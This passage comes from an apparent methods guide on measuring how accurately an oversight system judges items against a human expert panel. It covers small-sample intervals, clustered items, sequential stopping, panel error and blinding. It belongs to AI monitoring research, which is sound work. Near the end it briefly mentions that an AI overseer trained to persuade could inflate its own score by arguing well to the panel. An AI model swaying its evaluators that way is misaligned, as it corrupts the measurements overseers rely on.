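*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that decides, for each item, which raters to consult and how likely the item should be to get a true label. It bases these decisions on a prediction of how wrong each available rater is likely to be, made from features that cost almost nothing to collect, such as the length of a text. One test used a small and a large language model as raters to estimate how often AI-written summaries of hospital patients' laboratory results matched the records. The method's intervals could be narrower than those from methods with a single rater, but the size of the gain varied with the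 raters' costs, their patterns of error and the budget. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the fully labelled items that the method needs beforehand to learn the raters' errors. In an oversight test, the panel would have to supply those labels.

*Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation* presents a method for labeling items that can receive several cheap labels before an expert sees them. For each item, the method either gets another cheap label or sends the item to the expert, for example when the cheap labels conflict. The expert therefore doesn't see a random sample of items. The paper's estimator accounts for this and, under mild conditions, approaches the right answer as the data grow.

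## Confidence intervals from a small panel sample, and stopping early

The combined estimate of the first overseer's accuracy is 0.821, with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.776 to 0.866. If the experimenter repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain the true accuracy. The share that do is called the interval's *coverage*.

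This interval, also called the Wald interval, is reliable if the estimate roughly follows a normal distribution and the checked items give a good estimate of how much the verdicts vary. Both assumptions are reasonable with 200 checked items and 39 mistakes among them, but not if the panel checks few items or the overseer is nearly always right. With 30 checks of a 98% accurate overseer, the panel finds no mistakes more than half the time, and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The interval therefore contains the true accuracy 45% of the time instead of 95%. With 100 checks, this rises only to 87%.

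Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions, drawing true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

Double sampling makes the problem appear sooner, because the estimator needs a separate rate for each group. In the running example, the overseer is right on 94% of the items where it agrees with the expert. A panel that checks 20 items has a 38% chance of finding no mistakes among the agreements. The formula then treats the overseer's accuracy on the agreements, which make up 78% of all items, as known exactly.

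### When the panel finds no flaws in a group

The group that both raters passed has 600 items. The panel checked 115 of them and found seven flaws. If it had found none, the estimated flaw rate in the group would be zero, and so would the group's contribution to the standard error, but the 485 unchecked items could still contain flaws. If a share t of the group is flawed, the chance of finding none in 115 checks is (1 − t)¹¹⁵. This is 5% when t is 0.026, so a flaw rate of up to about 2.6% is compatible with finding none. That would be about 15 flawed items, or roughly 1.5% of the test. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick approximation of this upper limit on the flaw rate.

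With no flaws in this group, the overseer's estimated sensitivity would be about 221/285 = 0.775. Fifteen hidden flaws would lower it to 221/300 = 0.737. The effect is much larger when flaws are rare. Suppose both raters pass 900 of 1,000 items, and the panel checks 180 of those and finds no flaws. The other groups contain 40 flaws, of which the overseer caught 36, so its estimated sensitivity is 36/40 = 0.90. But the 900 items could contain 15 more flaws, which would lower the sensitivity to 36/55 = 0.65.

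### Intervals that allow for unseen mistakes

*Adjusted counts* are the simplest remedy. The experimenter first adds one flawed and one sound item to each group's checked items, so that 0 out of 115 becomes 1 out of 117. Lee and colleagues build this into their interval for the Rogan-Gladen estimate, adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each of the judge's two error rates, and about 1.92 of each to the counts behind the raw score. The same step works for the post-stratified estimator. In the running example, it changes the accuracy interval only slightly, to 0.773–0.862. If the panel had found no flaws in the largest group, the sensitivity interval would move from 0.71–0.85 to 0.69–0.84.

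The Wilson interval does something similar for a single rate. If y of n checked items are flawed and z is 1.96, it runs from

[y + z²/2 − z√(y(n − y)/n + z²/4)]/(n + z²)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. With no flaws in 115 checks, this gives 0 to 3.2%.

A likelihood interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. When the panel finds no flaws, the log-likelihood is 115 log(1 − t), and the interval ends at 1.7%. This interval is too short, because if the true rate were just above 1.7%, the panel would still find no flaws about 15% of the time, and the interval would then exclude the true rate.

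A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible each rate is before the panel reports. If the prior treats all rates as equally plausible, finding y flaws in n checks gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + y and 1 + n − y, and the interval is its middle 95%. To get an interval for the overseer's accuracy or sensitivity, the analyst draws values for each group's flaw rate and share, calculates the accuracy or sensitivity from them, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

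The *bootstrap* draws new samples from the checked items themselves, with replacement, and looks at how much the estimate varies. It can't help here, since every new sample from 115 sound items contains only sound items. The table shows where the two-sided 95% intervals end. The Bayesian and Wilson intervals end a little above the earlier limit of 2.6%, because that limit put all of the 5% risk on one side:

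| Method | Upper limit for the group's flaw rate | Flaws among the 600 items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrap | 0 | 0 |
| Likelihood | 1.7% | 10 |
| Adjusted counts (one of each) | 2.5% | 15 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 3.1% | 19 |
| Wilson | 3.2% | 19 |

In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the coverage of the Wilson and Bayesian intervals was close to correct at every sample size, and the bootstrap did about as badly as the ordinary interval. The setup favoured the Bayesian intervals, because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution as the prior, but the Wilson interval had no such advantage. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for AI evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

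The bootstrap can still help adjust another method. Helmers (1998), in *Inference on rare errors using asymptotic expansions and bootstrap calibration*, considered audits in which few items are wrong but some errors are large. He first corrected the normal approximation for the resulting skewness, then used the bootstrap to adjust the coverage of the upper confidence limit.

Two studies tested intervals for proportions estimated from classifications that contain errors. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a binomial proportion using one-sample misclassified binary data* (*Statistica Neerlandica*, 2015) covers exactly this design and compares an ordinary Wald interval with a modified one. Only the modified interval had close to the intended coverage. In *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023), an adjusted Bayesian interval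 generally had better coverage than the Wald interval and was typically narrower.

### A second auditor who finds nothing

Dutch regulators faced this problem with social security payments, which cost more than €22 billion a year. An internal auditor at one of the paying companies found 16 errors in 500 randomly chosen payments, an error rate of 3.2% with a 95% upper limit of 4.8%. The supervisor then had its own expert recheck a random 53 of the 500. The expert confirmed the two errors the auditor had found among these, and found one more among the 51 payments the auditor had passed.

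Moors, van der Genugten and Strijbosch (2000), in *Repeated audit controls*, derived an upper limit for the simpler auditing model described earlier, which has no false alarms. Raats and Moors (2003), in *Double checking auditors*, added false alarms and a Bayesian analysis, which Raats later included in her thesis. The thesis, *Monotone Missing Data and Repeated Controls of Fallible Auditors* (Raats, 2004), also shows what would have happened if the expert had found no missed errors. These are the results for an auditor who never invents errors:

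| | Estimated error rate | Classical upper limit | Bayesian upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recheck, auditor assumed perfect | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Recheck finds no missed errors | 3.2% | 9.2% | 7.7% |
| Recheck finds one missed error (the real result) | 5.1% | 12.0% | 10.5% |

If the recheck had found no errors, the estimate would have stayed the same, but the classical upper limit would have nearly doubled. Most of that increase comes from the small number of rechecks. Finding no errors in 51 payments is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.7%, and the auditor had passed 96.8% of the payments. Adding 0.968 × 5.7% to the 3.2% already found gives 8.7%, close to the limit in the table. The first limit of 4.8% was too low because it was calculated as if the auditor missed nothing.

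The classical limit is the highest error rate that, for some set of auditor error rates, would give an estimate as low as the observed one at least 5% of the time. It therefore allows for the worst possible auditor, who in this case misses about 91% of errors. The Bayesian limit instead averages over the auditor's possible error rates, so it depends on the prior. When Raats and Moors used a prior under which the auditor very probably misses fewer than half of all errors, the Bayesian limit for the real data fell from 10.5% to 7.5%. The prior matters this much because the only direct evidence of how often the auditor misses errors came from the three true errors in the recheck.

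Raats also simulated coverage, using error rates that Barnett and colleagues had studied. With 1,000 records, 100 rechecks and a true error rate of 10%, the classical 95% upper limit covered the true rate in 98% to almost 100% of simulations, so it was higher than necessary. With 50 records and 20 rechecks, the Bayesian limit covered the true rate in 94.8% to 99.8% of simulations. An experimenter who uses an informative prior for an oversight test should also report the limit under a uniform prior, so readers can see how much of the precision comes from the informative one.

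### Items from the same source

All of these intervals treat the items as independent. Test items often come in clusters, such as ten claims from one research plan or several bugs in one program, and an overseer that misunderstands the plan may be wrong about most of the claims. The ordinary interval is then too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues give a standard correction to the variance of a simple average:

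corrected variance = ordinary variance + (1/N²) Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ),

where y is an item's score, ȳ is the average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items from the same source. If every source has m items and scores from the same source have a correlation of ρ, this multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For the post-stratified estimate, the effect depends on what the score is meant to describe. Part of its variance comes from which 1,000 items are in the test, and part from which 200 of them the panel checks:

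0.147/1,000 + 0.8 × 0.097/200 = 0.00015 + 0.00039.

If the experimenter cares only about these 1,000 items, the first part disappears. The standard error is then 2.0 points, and clustering doesn't matter because the panel's items are a random draw. If the score should also apply to new sources, clustering inflates the first part. With 100 sources of ten items each and a within-source correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises from 2.3 to 2.8 points. With 20 sources of fifty items each, it is 4.4 points, and it would still be 4.0 if the panel checked every item, so getting it much lower would require more sources.

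A panel might prefer to draw whole sources, since reading a long research plan takes much of its time, but this clusters the checked items. If the panel draws 20 sources and checks ten items from each, and the errors in predicting its verdicts have a correlation of 0.2 within a source, the 200 verdicts give about as much precision as 71 verdicts on items drawn individually at random.

Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly declared a difference between at least two of the systems in 18.8% of simulations. Correcting for repositories reduced this to 3.5%. But the correction needs many sources of tasks, such as repositories. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals with the corrected variance still had the wrong coverage in small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian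 model with a separate accuracy for each source.

When one expert labels every item, the labels are also dependent, because that person's habits affect all 1,000 of them. The interval for the overseer's accuracy is still valid, because the panel measures how this expert's labels relate to the truth on these items, and bad habits only make the labels less informative. But the expert's estimated accuracy of 0.865 describes only that person. Labeling more items would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how much experts differ.

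### Checking the results before the panel has finished

Panel verdicts arrive slowly, and an experimenter may want to stop paying for them once the answer looks clear. But each time the experimenter checks an ordinary confidence interval as verdicts come in, there is another chance that it misses the true value. With five equally spaced checks, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses is about 14%. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recomputed the interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The ordinary interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals designed to contain the true value at every check, did so in 99.5%.

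The confidence sequence works like a series of bets. To test whether the overseer's accuracy could be 0.90, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that it is lower. In the simplest case, the panel judges every item, and the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.95 each time the overseer is right and by 1.45 each time it is wrong. If the accuracy really is 0.90, the bet is fair, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1.45 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the money reaches $20, the experimenter can rule out 0.90 with 95% confidence, however often they have checked the results. If the true accuracy is 0.80, reaching $20 takes roughly 90 verdicts.

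The confidence sequence consists of all the accuracies that such bets haven't ruled out. For each candidate accuracy θ, Ameur and colleagues split the starting money between bets that the truth is higher and bets that it is lower, and among several bet sizes λ. Each item multiplies the money in a bet by 1 + λW or 1 − λW, where

W = m − θ + (C/φ)(Y − m).

Apart from −θ, this is the item's term in the AIPW formula. Here m is the prediction from the cheap labels, φ is the checking probability, and C is 1 if the panel checks the item. W averages zero when θ is correct, so unchecked items can contribute evidence too. The bet size must be smaller than the lowest checking probability, or a single checked item could make the gambler's money negative.

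The experimenter can change the predictions and checking rates during the study, but only based on earlier items. The overseer must stay the same, and the items must be independent draws from a larger supply. The guarantee doesn't cover clustered items or a score that describes only a small fixed set, where each verdict changes the average of the remaining items.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals. For normal data with a known variance, a common type of confidence sequence is at least about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval, even at the sample size for which it is tuned. That would widen the running example's margin from 4.5 points to about 7, and getting back to 4.5 would take about 2.4 times as many verdicts.

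Practical results suggest a similar increase in the number of labels needed to allow early stopping. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combined AI labels on every item with random human checks, which were more frequent for items whose human label was hard to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, its confidence sequence needed about 870 human labels to reach a total width of 0.10, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. But an ordinary interval with the sample size fixed in advance needs at most about 385 random human labels to reach that width, even without AI labels.

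A confidence sequence is therefore a poor choice if the experimenter will probably use the whole budget anyway. If a few looks are enough, planning them in advance gives narrower intervals. With five planned looks, for example, the experimenter can use a 99% interval at each. The chance that any of the five misses the true value is then at most 5%, and the intervals are only 1.31 times as wide as ordinary 95% intervals.

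### Tests that decide when to stop

An experimenter who only has to decide whether an overseer is good enough can use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The test compares two accuracies, say 77% (not good enough) and 82% (good enough). After each panel verdict, the experimenter updates a running total by adding the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that result at 82% accuracy divided by its probability at 77%. The total rises by log(0.82/0.77) = 0.063 if the overseer was correct and changes by log(0.18/0.23) = −0.245 if it was wrong. The experimenter accepts the overseer when the total reaches log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and rejects it when the total falls to log(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. These thresholds limit the risk of accepting a 77% overseer to about 5% and the risk of rejecting an 82% one to about 20%.

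A fixed-size test with the same risks needs about 413 panel verdicts. The sequential test needs about 255 on average if the overseer's accuracy is 82%, and about 170 if it is 77%. Individual runs can need more than 413 verdicts, so the experimenter still needs a reserve. The accuracy observed when the test stops is a biased estimate, because a lucky streak can end the test.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's test, which uses a single source of evidence, to a choice between cheap and expensive sources. For each item, the method gets only an AI label, goes directly to a human, or gets an AI label and then decides whether a human should check it. The choice depends on the costs, the AI's output, and which hypothesis the evidence favors so far. The experimenter buys a fixed pool of items in advance, and if the pool runs out, a fallback test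 decides the result. In the paper's numerical examples, the method cost up to 39% less than using only humans or only the AI, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive.

In an oversight test, the single expert would replace the AI in Ham and colleagues' method, and the panel would replace the human. The method counts the expert's label as evidence even when the panel doesn't check it, so it needs the expert's error rates. Ham and colleagues estimate the AI's error rates from a pilot in which the AI and the human label the same items, with safeguards for the uncertainty in the estimates. The expert's error rates differ between overseers, so the panel would have to label a new pilot sample for each one, which would use up some of the savings.

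## When the panel is wrong

All the scores so far are calculated as if the panel were always right. A random panel check measures how often the overseer agrees with the panel, which can differ from the overseer's accuracy when the panel makes mistakes. The formula for the single expert's labels applies again. An overseer with true accuracy A agrees with the panel on a share A − e + 2q of the items, where e is now the panel's error rate and q is the share that both get wrong.

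Suppose the panel in the running example errs on 5% of items. The measured accuracy of 0.821 then implies that the overseer's true accuracy is A = 0.871 − 2q, where q is the share of items that both the panel and the overseer get wrong. If their errors are independent, q is 0.05(1 − A) and the true accuracy is 0.857. With no assumption about how the errors are related, q can be anything from 0 to 0.05, so the true accuracy lies between 0.771 and 0.871.

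Sensitivity is even less certain. The measured value is 0.688, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.82, depending on which 50 of the 1,000 items the panel gets wrong. *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports a small simulation in which the reference labels came from two coders who were each right 80% of the time, with a third to break ties. Measured against those labels, an AI classifier that found 81% of the relevant texts appeared to find only 63%, even though its errors were unrelated to the coders'.

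Unrelated errors make a good overseer look worse than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake. Shared errors are dangerous because they hide flaws. If all 50 of the panel's errors are flaws that both it and the overseer missed, the overseer's true sensitivity is 0.60 and its accuracy is 0.771, but the data look exactly the same as if the panel were perfect. Shared errors can also reverse a ranking, as they can with single expert labels.

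A larger panel sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. If the panel judged all 1,000 items and the overseer again scored 0.821, the 95% interval would be 0.797–0.845, which excludes 0.857, the correct value if the errors are unrelated.

Paying for a more careful panel can be better than paying for more verdicts. If the errors are unrelated and the true accuracy is 0.857, 200 verdicts from a panel that errs on 5% of items give a typical total error of about 4.2 percentage points. For the same money, 100 verdicts from a panel that costs twice as much per verdict and errs on 2% of items give about 3.5 points.

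### Votes and discussion

Medical researchers have long used expert panels to evaluate tests for diseases that no single test can diagnose conclusively. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 such studies in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. Of the studies that reported panel size, 46% used two members and 29% used three. In 51 studies the panel decided in a joint meeting, while 17 studies combined members' individual judgements. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a later review of 318 studies, found a median of three experts per panel.

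In theory, a vote removes most individual errors. If three members are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time, and a majority of five is right 97% of the time. *As if sand were stone* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2020) estimates the accuracy of a majority label this way for raters who label independently and have constant error rates. But if 4% of the items mislead every member, a majority of three with the same individual accuracy is right only 92.5% of the time, and no panel size can raise accuracy above 96%.

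Discussion can recover a flaw that only one panel member noticed. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic eye disease, first separately and then by discussing every disagreement until they reached consensus. Individually, the specialists had found 74% to 82% of the cases that the consensus graded moderate or worse. A majority vote would have found 88%, so the other 12% were found only through discussion. Some disagreements were about dust spots that looked like lesions, and others were about the boundaries between grades.

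The choice of reference also changed what Krause and colleagues could learn about their AI system. When they used the majority vote to measure its detection of mild or worse disease, sharper images improved its AUROC by only about 1%. With the consensus grades, its AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. However, the same three specialists produced the consensus and discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so they would not have corrected a case that all three had missed.

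Discussion can favour a panel's most dominant members or those who seem most expert. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, saw this happen when sleep technologists settled disagreements in person and by video. For the main study they therefore moved the discussion online, hid the members' identities, and had each member in turn review the disputed cases and cite a rule from the official guidelines for each decision.

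An experimenter can get the advantages of both methods by collecting independent written verdicts, then holding an anonymous discussion. Keeping the independent verdicts is worthwhile because they show how much the panel members initially disagreed. Nobody can calculate this for *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, because five clinicians had to agree unanimously on each image and the researchers kept no individual ratings.

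### How reliable panels are

Well-trained panels can agree closely if the task has clear rules. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019) had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 images. One panel met in person and four worked through an online tool. Each online panel's agreement with the in-person panel was between 0.92 and 0.96 on a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, penalises large differences in grade more than small ones, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The two online panels that used a checklist of visible features needed fewer rounds to reach consensus. The panels were consistent, but they could still have shared mistakes.

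The sleep panels were much less successful. Thirty-six experts, in twelve panels of three, classified 10,349 half-minute recordings into five sleep stages. At least one member disagreed on 44% of the recordings, and 37% of those disputes remained after three rounds of review, leaving about 16% of all recordings unsettled.

The closest evidence on AI oversight comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, with four scoring each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs that scored a proposal did not talk to each other, so comparing them is a little like comparing two small panels.

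Researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, when chance would give 50%. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. It was 68% for those, based on just 65 comparisons. The final benchmark keeps only strong preferences with a large gap in scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that humans agree with its labels 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 of its 92 proposal pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

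If each comparison has a right answer and two equally good panels err independently, agreement of 68% means that each panel is right 80% of the time. An overseer whose errors are unrelated to such a panel's can score at most 0.80 against it, even if the overseer is always right. If their errors can be related, a measured score of 0.821 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98.

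The discussion transcripts help to explain the low agreement. Baig and colleagues attribute 32% of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, all of which a careful panel could correct. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, and more discussion may not settle these. The researchers also had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, as calculated by a reader commenting on *TASTE*. Deciding whether a proposal contains a definite flaw may also be easier than choosing the better of two proposals, so a slow, specialised panel would probably agree more often than these figures suggest.

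When flaws are rare, a panel's high overall agreement rate is weak evidence that its members find the same flaws. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers agreed on the correctness of 95.5% of 200 actions, but their kappa was only 0.17. One reviewer called eight actions incorrect, while the other called none incorrect and three uncertain.

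Having the panel judge some cases twice is a simple check on its consistency. Bertens and colleagues recommend that the panel reassess a sample of cases without knowing its earlier verdicts, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest adding repeated cases to each rater's list unannounced. If a panel errs at random on 5% of items each time, 9.5% of its verdicts should change between rounds. But if the panel misunderstands an item in the same way both times, its verdicts will match and the check will miss the error. Few researchers have measured this consistency, and only seven of the 81 studies in the review reported the reproducibility of joint decisions.

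### What the panel should see

A panel that knows the overseer's verdict may give it too much weight. Medical researchers call this *incorporation bias*, because the result of the test under study becomes part of the truth used to score it. In the running example, the panel disagrees with the overseer on about 17.9% of items. If seeing the overseer's verdicts led the panel to adopt them on one in ten of these items, the score would rise by 1.8 points, whether or not those verdicts were correct.

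Showing the panel the single expert's label also causes bias. The more the panel follows the expert, the more of the expert's errors it adopts, and the closer the overseer's score moves to the uncorrected 0.780. The expert also appears more accurate than they are, so the experimenter overestimates K and buys too few panel verdicts in the next test.

Blinding the panel takes some care because other parts of the record can reveal a verdict. In *Taking a closer look*, a trial of a diagnostic app in urgent care, the expert committee reviewed cases in random order, without seeing the treating doctors' diagnoses or prescribed treatments. In an oversight test, the experimenter should remove the overseer's comments and any corrections made in response to them. Sending the panel a random sample also helps, because the members can't infer from an item's presence that somebody found it suspicious.

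*Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence* describes an unblinded version of discrepant resolution, the practice of rechecking only disagreements. When the AI system disagreed with a panel of three experts, an outside expert saw both answers and decided which was right.

There is a good argument for showing the panel more, however. An overseer may find a failing test case or a decisive paper that the panel would have missed. A blind panel then calls the item sound and marks the overseer's correct judgment as an error. This becomes more likely as overseers improve. Bertens and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in medicine, where withholding a test's result can cause wrong diagnoses.

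They suggest *staged unblinding*, which two of the studies they reviewed had used. The panel first records a verdict without the test result, then sees the result and records a second verdict. In an oversight test, the panel should see the evidence at the second stage but not who found it, and should see the reasons for thinking an item sound as well as those for thinking it flawed. The panel should also reconsider all the checked items, since reopening only its disagreements with the overseer would repeat the dental study's mistake.

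The experimenter can then report two scores. The blind score may be too low if the overseer knows more than the panel. The second score may be too high for an overseer that argues well, particularly if it is an AI system that was rewarded in training for persuading people. Evidence that the panel can verify, such as code that crashes when run, deserves more trust than a plausible argument.

Telling reviewers the outcome also unblinds them. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in long tasks, reviewers learned the outcome and then said which of two options was better. Of their 172 clear preferences, 170 matched the benchmark's label. The outcome may be good evidence of which option was better, but this agreement can't show that people would have chosen the same option beforehand.

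### Items with no settled answer

Some panels will still be divided after their discussion, and medical studies handle such cases in different ways. *Bacterial vs viral etiology of fever* calculated accuracy without the patients whose infections the experts could not classify. In *Host biomarkers and combinatorial scores*, experts could first answer "indeterminate", but then had to choose between bacterial and viral, and the majority decided.

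Leaving out unsettled items usually raises the overseer's score, because those items tend to be the hard ones. Forcing the panel to choose keeps them in the test but records a nearly random answer as the truth. It is more honest to calculate the score twice, first counting the overseer as wrong on every unsettled item and then as right on every one. The gap between the two scores equals the estimated share of unsettled items in the test. If the panel could not settle 16% of the items, as in the sleep study, the gap would be 16 percentage points.

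This range makes sense if each item has a right answer that the panel failed to find. If experts disagree because they value different things, there may be no right answer. The experimenter can then label the item with the share of members who call it flawed, one of the methods Cabitza and colleagues describe for combining raters. If three of five members call an item flawed, an overseer that flags it scores 0.6 and one that passes it scores 0.4. The post-stratified estimator still works, because it only needs the average score in each group. But the result now measures how well the overseer predicts expert opinion, and even a perfect predictor scores less than 1. Members also have to vote before they discuss the item, or the shares will partly reflect who argued best.

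### Allowing for panel error

The simplest remedy is to report a range. The table shows the overseer's true accuracy for different rates of panel error, given the measured 0.821:

| Panel errs on | Overseer shares none of the errors | Errors unrelated | Overseer shares half | Overseer shares all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.841 | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.801 |
| 5% | 0.871 | 0.857 | 0.821 | 0.771 |
| 10% | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.821 | 0.721 |

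These figures leave out sampling error. Widening the 5% row by the usual 4.5 points at each end gives a range of 0.726 to 0.916. If the overseer needs an accuracy of 77%, the ordinary interval lies just above that threshold, but a panel error rate of 1% would bring its lower end below 77% if the overseer shared all the errors.

An experimenter who has kept the individual votes can also recalculate the result with each panel member's labels in turn. *DelegationBench* did this for a correlation between two measures of how AI models behave. The correlation was −0.76 under a strict automatic rule, but −0.21 with one reviewer's labels and −0.39 with the other's, so the paper concluded that the strong correlation depended on the rule.

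To find out how often the panel errs, the experimenter can send a random subset of the checked items to a second panel that does not know the first panel's verdicts. If the second panel has much more time or expertise, its verdicts can be treated as the truth, and the design gains another phase, as in Erdem's three-phase sampling. This design still assumes an infallible judge, but the assumption now applies to the second panel.

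If the second panel is only as accurate as the first, their disagreements can still be used to estimate the error rate. Two panels that each err independently on 5% of items should disagree on 9.5%. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear disorder, divided six experts into two panels and gave both the same 20 randomly chosen patients. Twenty patients are too few to measure an error rate well. If two panels disagree on two of 20 items, the 95% interval for their disagreement rate runs from about 3% to 30%, so each panel's error rate might be anywhere from 1% to 18%. The calculation also assumes conditional independence, which the random panel check was supposed to make unnecessary. If both panels make the same mistakes, they agree on those items and the estimated error rate is too low.

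Planting known flaws in some items tests for blind spots more directly. But a panel that catches planted flaws may still miss the kinds that occur naturally.

An experimenter who has estimated the panel's error rates can use a formula to correct the overseer's score. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive such a formula for human reviewers who sometimes accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Their formula is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the human reviewer in place of the AI judge.

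Suppose the panel catches 95% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. Its measured flaw rate of 0.321 then corresponds to a true rate of (0.321 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.301. The overseer and the panel both flag 22.1% of the items, and the overseer alone flags 30%. If their errors are conditionally independent, the share of items that are truly flawed and flagged by the overseer is

(0.221 − 0.05 × 0.300)/0.90 = 0.229.

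Dividing by 0.301 gives a sensitivity of 0.76, compared with the measured 0.688. The corrected specificity is 0.90 and the corrected accuracy is 0.857, as before.

Choi and colleagues state that their correction assumes conditional independence, and it can make the score less accurate when that assumption is false. If the overseer shares half of the panel's errors, the measured accuracy of 0.821 is already right and the correction raises it to 0.857. If the overseer shares all of them, the true accuracy is 0.771 and the correction moves the score further from it. The formula also requires the panel's error rates to be the same for easy and hard items, which is doubtful if some flaws are subtle.

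Correcting for the panel's mistakes also requires measuring the panel's error rates on items whose true status is known. With 30 flawed and 70 sound items, uncertainty in those rates alone gives the corrected flaw rate a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, however many other items the panel judges. Choi and colleagues derived this extension but did not test it, because their experiments used multiple-choice questions with known answers.
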